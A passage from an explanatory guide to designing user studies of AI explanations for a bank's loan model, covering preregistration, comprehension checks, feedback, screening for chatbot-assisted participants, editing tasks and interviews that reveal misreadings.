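The preregistration should name one main comparison, one main measure and the reasons for excluding participants. In the second fraud study, a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called LIME the best method or the worst. Mishra and colleagues registered in advance that they would test only for an improvement from explanations. The improvement was significant on that test (p = 0.025), but it would have been borderline on a test for a change in either direction. Because they registered the plan, readers can judge the result knowing that the test was chosen in advance.

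A pilot shows how long the study takes and whether people understand it. Many participants may not understand it. *CoAX* (2026) kept 335 participants and excluded another 165 who failed what the researchers considered a straightforward comprehension check. At that rate, the bank would have to recruit about 480 people to end up with 320.

It is best to check comprehension before assigning people to conditions, as Baer and colleagues did. If the check comes afterwards and one condition is harder to understand, more people will drop out of it, and those who remain may be unusually able. The researchers would then be comparing different kinds of people.

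During the study, the software should record how long people spend on each case and whether they open the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often didn't read explanations in detail and paid more attention when the AI's suggestion surprised them. These records help show whether people didn't read an explanation or read it but couldn't use it, two problems that may result in the same accuracy but need different fixes.

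### Practice and feedback

People may need time to learn when an AI is reliable, and most studies give them little chance to do so. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The typical study had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice, and participants were never told the right answers. Only 10 studies included conditions with this feedback.

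Berger and colleagues compared the accuracy of people working with an AI to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, the two together did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

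This could mean that explanations help once people can check them against results. For example, an officer might learn that the AI is usually wrong when it puts a lot of weight on a recent change of job. But none of the studies varied whether people got feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. To test this, a researcher could give feedback to a random half of each group.

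The bank should otherwise match the feedback that officers get at work. A loan may take years to go bad, so telling officers the outcome after each case could make the explanations look more useful than they would be on the job. If the bank plans to train its officers, it can give feedback on practice cases and withhold it during the test. Hullman and colleagues point out that feedback during the test changes what participants know from one case to the next. If the bank does give feedback during the test, it should report early and late cases separately, because an average would mix beginners' decisions with those of people who had learned.

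### Choosing participants and checking who answered

Crowd workers are suitable when the intended users are members of the public. Mishra and colleagues recruited people who had bought or assessed a used car and excluded professional dealers. A test for loan applicants could recruit crowd workers in a similar way, but a test for loan officers needs people who can recognize a risky application. Experts are scarce, as the fraud studies found, so the bank could use crowd workers to find confusing wording and save its officers for the main test. It shouldn't discard an explanation just because crowd workers couldn't use it.

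Online participants may also ask a chatbot for the answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with their records on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. About two-thirds used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions, and this share did not rise over more than three years. Five percent of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

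At that level, the effect on most studies would be small. If 1% of answers came from a chatbot and were the same with or without the explanation, a true improvement of 5 points would appear as 4.95. But the figure leaves out other AI services, which most of these people also used. The problem would be worst in the group that is supposed to work without AI, since any AI help they got would make the bank's own AI look less useful.

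About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, so checking only written answers would miss many of them. Written answers are also hard to judge. In the survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written responses, most often because of their style, which is an unreliable sign. Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking each worker's record across many studies as well as single responses.

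Software agents can now complete whole surveys by themselves. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these agents and found that no single check caught them all. Written answers distinguished them from people best. An online study should therefore combine several checks and include at least one written question. Before seeing the results, the researchers should decide which failed checks will exclude a participant.

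### Asking people to change the model's output

Some users need to know what would change a model's answer, as well as whether to accept it. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and an auditor may look for changes that would fool the model. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested people's ability to find such changes, using models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake.

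Participants read a review and guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence or change its answer, and they could see the confidence update as they typed. They weren't allowed to change what the review said about the stay. For example, they could change "my husband and I" to "we", but they couldn't add a complaint about a rude receptionist. A test review without an explanation followed every two practice reviews, so people had to use what they had learned. The 173 crowd workers each did 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews.

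One of the models was BERT, a neural network whose workings nobody can read directly. Some participants saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, another method that scores the effect of each word. Others saw words highlighted according to the weights of a simple linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT. One group also saw the 20 words with the strongest link to each answer in the linear model.

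| Explanation during practice | Guessed BERT's answer | Changed its answer in the test | Average fall in its confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the simple model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, with the word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

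No explanation significantly improved people's guesses of BERT's answers, so a forward-simulation test alone would have shown no benefit. In the editing test, people who had seen the word lists did much better than those who had seen no explanation. They may have learned a few words that push BERT toward one answer without being able to weigh everything in a review, which they would need to do to guess its answer. They had also seen the most material, with 40 words on top of the highlights, so choosing the smallest explanation would have ruled out the most useful one.

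The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. Arora and colleagues say that the weights of a separate linear model significantly helped people reduce that model's confidence in the test, by about 3 points. But the interval they report runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero, and each group had only about 25 people.

The edits also showed whether people used the explanations. About half of participants' first edits fell on the most highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% if they had chosen words at random. A study of loan applicants could use the same method by letting them change details of an application and see what the model does. It would need limits like those on the review edits, so that people only made changes they could make in real life.

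### Interviews that reveal misreadings

Accuracy can show that an explanation failed, but rarely why. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score, asked what could be learned from each, and had them describe their reasoning. People usually understood what an explanation showed. When they needed information it didn't show, they rarely noticed that it was missing, and instead inferred an answer by guessing how the explanation worked.

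| Explanation | What it shows | What people wrongly concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each fact raised or lowered this score | Four people thought it also showed what would happen if a fact changed |
| Smallest changes | What would have to change to reach a target score | Seven thought the facts that had to change were the most important ones |
| Curves | How the score would change if one fact varied | All nine thought the size or shape of a curve showed how important the fact was |

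Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though the right information was on the screen. Some people thought one explanation confirmed what they had misread in another.

Xuan and colleagues then turned the misreadings into a test for 316 people. Each of the 10 questions included the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to 6 of them. People who had seen only an explanation with a short description recognised 28.7% of these unanswerable questions when the explanation showed feature importance, and 16.4% when it showed the curves. If the test had included only answerable questions, these people would have appeared to understand the explanations fairly well.

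Other participants had practised with a chat assistant that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show and then offered a different one that could answer their question. They took the test without the assistant and recognised 65.7% and 60.6% of the unanswerable questions. They also did better on the answerable questions, which suggests they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. However, they had spent more time on the study, which could explain some of the improvement. The test measured only whether people read the explanations correctly, so the bank would still need to find out whether its officers made better decisions.

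A few interviews before the main study could reveal misreadings of the explanations. If an officer reads "recent change of address lowered the score" as advice to tell applicants not to move house, the bank should change the wording before it tests 320 people.

### When a size measure is enough

If the bank only needs to know whether a rule list will fit on a printed card, or how many facts an applicant must supply, it can count the rules or facts. Counting is also enough to test any claim about size itself, such as that one algorithm finds smaller trees than another.

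The bank can also use a count instead of measuring reading time if earlier tests have shown that the count predicts it for the same kind of explanation, reader and task. In the tests of decision trees, for example, question depth was the best predictor. The bank should use the count only for sizes within the range those tests covered, and it shouldn't assume that a shorter reading time means better decisions.

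If two models are equally accurate and the bank has no other evidence about them, choosing the smaller one is a sensible default. The bank can also use size to narrow fifty candidates down to a few for testing. It should keep at least one larger model among those few, since otherwise it won't find out whether the larger one would have helped its officers more.
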